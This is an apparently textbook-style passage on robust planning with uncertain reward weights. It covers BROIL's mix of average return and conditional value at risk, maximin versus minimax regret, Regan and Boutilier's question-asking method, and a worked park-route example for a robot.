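Planning for the mean ignores the spread of the weights, and planning for the worst case ignores how unlikely the worst weights are. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine the two. Their method, BROIL, maximises

λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × (conditional value at risk),

where the designer sets λ between 0 and 1. The conditional value at risk at level α is the average return over the worst 1 − α of cases, so α = 0.95 covers the worst 5%. At α = 0 it is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the worst case. Financial firms have used it for a long time.

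If r is again uniform between 0.5 and 4 and α = 0.9, the worst tenth of cases has r between 3.65 and 4, with a mean of 3.825. No route's cost falls as r increases, so every route has the same worst cases, and BROIL is equivalent to planning for the single value r = 2.25λ + 3.825(1 − λ). This equals 3, the boundary between B and C, at λ ≈ 0.52. The robot takes C at smaller, more cautious values of λ and B at larger ones.

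The risk term is the largest value, over all numbers σ, of σ − E[max(0, σ − X)]/(1 − α), where X is the return under the uncertain weights. With this form, Brown and colleagues can write the whole problem as a linear program over the frequencies of states and actions. Solving problems with thousands of states took a few hundred seconds on a laptop. In contrast, optimising a policy for the plain value at risk, the return at the edge of the worst 5%, is NP-hard.

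In the first experiment, a factory must decide whether to replace a machine's parts at each of four stages as the machine ages. Doing nothing is cheap on average, but its cost has a long tail that grows with age. A plan optimised for the average cost never replaces parts. With λ = 0 and α = 0.99, the plan replaces parts with some probability in the second and third stages and always in the fourth. Intermediate values of λ gave slightly lower expected return but much better results in the worst cases.

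The second experiment used a grid with white and red cells of unknown cost and a single demonstration that stayed on white. The robot had to plan from cells that the demonstration never visited. Planning for the average produced a short cut through the red cells. When BROIL with λ = 0 scored policies by return, its plan crossed one red cell, because white cells might have a high cost too. When it scored them by their lead over the demonstrator, its plan avoided red completely, because the demonstrator had visited only white cells and any red cell was a risk. Planning cautiously therefore does not determine a unique plan, even when the distribution over the weights is fixed.

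Both versions of BROIL beat a worst-case method and a risk-neutral method on average return and on robustness. But the comparison used the same sampled rewards that BROIL optimises for, so it favours BROIL and doesn't show which method does best when the true reward is unlike anything in the sample. Brown and colleagues say that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety. A later version, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), improves the policy in small steps instead of solving a linear program, so it also works for continuous states and actions.

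### Caution and the choice of the set

The main objection to robust plans is that they are too cautious, and that whoever draws the weight set largely decides the plan. The upper limit of 4 in the park came from a gardener's rough statement. If we keep the lower limit of 0.5 and raise the upper one, the robot switches from B to C at these values:

| Rule | Upper limit at which C replaces B |
|---|---|
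| Maximin | 3 |
| Average, with all values equally likely | 5.5 |
| Minimax regret, single route | 6 |

Maximin is the most sensitive to the upper limit, and it responds to that limit however unlikely the values near it are. Every rule that picks a single route still has a threshold at which its choice changes. In the park, the minimax-regret mixture changes smoothly instead, with the share of C growing from zero at an upper limit of 3.5 to 45% at 6.

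The scale of the weights matters as well, although it makes no difference to a single weight vector. Instead of fixing the step weight at 1, suppose we scale each weight vector in the range so that its two weights add up to 1. Every vector keeps its optimal route, but the costs become smaller where grass matters most:

| Rule | Step weight fixed at 1 | Weights add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | C | A |
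| Minimax regret, single route | B | B |
| Minimax regret, mixture | 86% B, 14% C | 94% B, 6% A |
| Average, with all values equally likely | B | B |

Maximin now sends the robot straight across the lawn. These rules compare amounts of reward between different weight vectors, so the vectors need a common scale. If a step takes the same amount of the gardener's time whatever the grass is worth, it makes sense to set that scale by fixing the step weight.

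Regan and Boutilier use regret instead of maximin to avoid excessive caution. With maximin, a weight vector that gives every route a low reward can determine the choice even if the routes hardly differ under it. Regret penalises a policy under a weight vector only if another policy would have done better there. Minimising the maximum regret also guarantees that, whichever weights in the set are the true ones, no policy would have beaten the chosen one by more than the minimax regret.

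#### Asking for more information

Another approach is to shrink the set by asking the user questions. Regan and Boutilier's method asks yes-or-no questions about whether a particular reward is at least the midpoint of its current range. To choose which reward to ask about, it multiplies the width of each reward's range by how often the robust plan or the opponent's competing policy collects that reward, and picks the largest product. Rewards that neither policy ever collects can stay uncertain.

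The tests used 20 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, each with 50 unknown rewards. On average, the method found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions and a provably optimal one after fewer than 100. It left about 68% of the original uncertainty, measured by the total length of the reward ranges. A method that always asked about the widest range left only 16%, but its regret fell more slowly. Questions based on regret even improved the worst-case return faster than questions based on maximin, except at the very start.

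In a larger test with 900 state-action pairs, a computer centre divided its resources between two servers. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the pairs. The questions chosen by maximin covered 68%. The simulated users in these tests always answered correctly, but real people may not.

Two answers can be enough to determine the optimal behaviour in the park. If the gardener says that sparing a cell is worth at least 2/3 of a step but less than three steps, B is optimal for every remaining r, even though r could still be anywhere in two thirds of the original range. Halving the range is less efficient here, because a question at 2.25 leaves a boundary inside the range whichever way the gardener answers. The best questions are at the boundaries, but asking them requires knowing where the boundaries are.

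#### Showing people the list

When people can make the final decision, Roijers and colleagues suggest showing them the best policy for each weighting instead of making a robust plan. People find it much easier to choose from a set of alternatives than to state their weights in advance. The planner would list schedules with their costs and delays for road maintenance, and routes A, B and C with their steps and grass cells for the park.

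This works for a decision that people make once and have time to discuss. A robot that arrives in an unfamiliar park has to choose a route before anyone has looked at a list, and its choice depends on the weight set and the rule its designers gave it.
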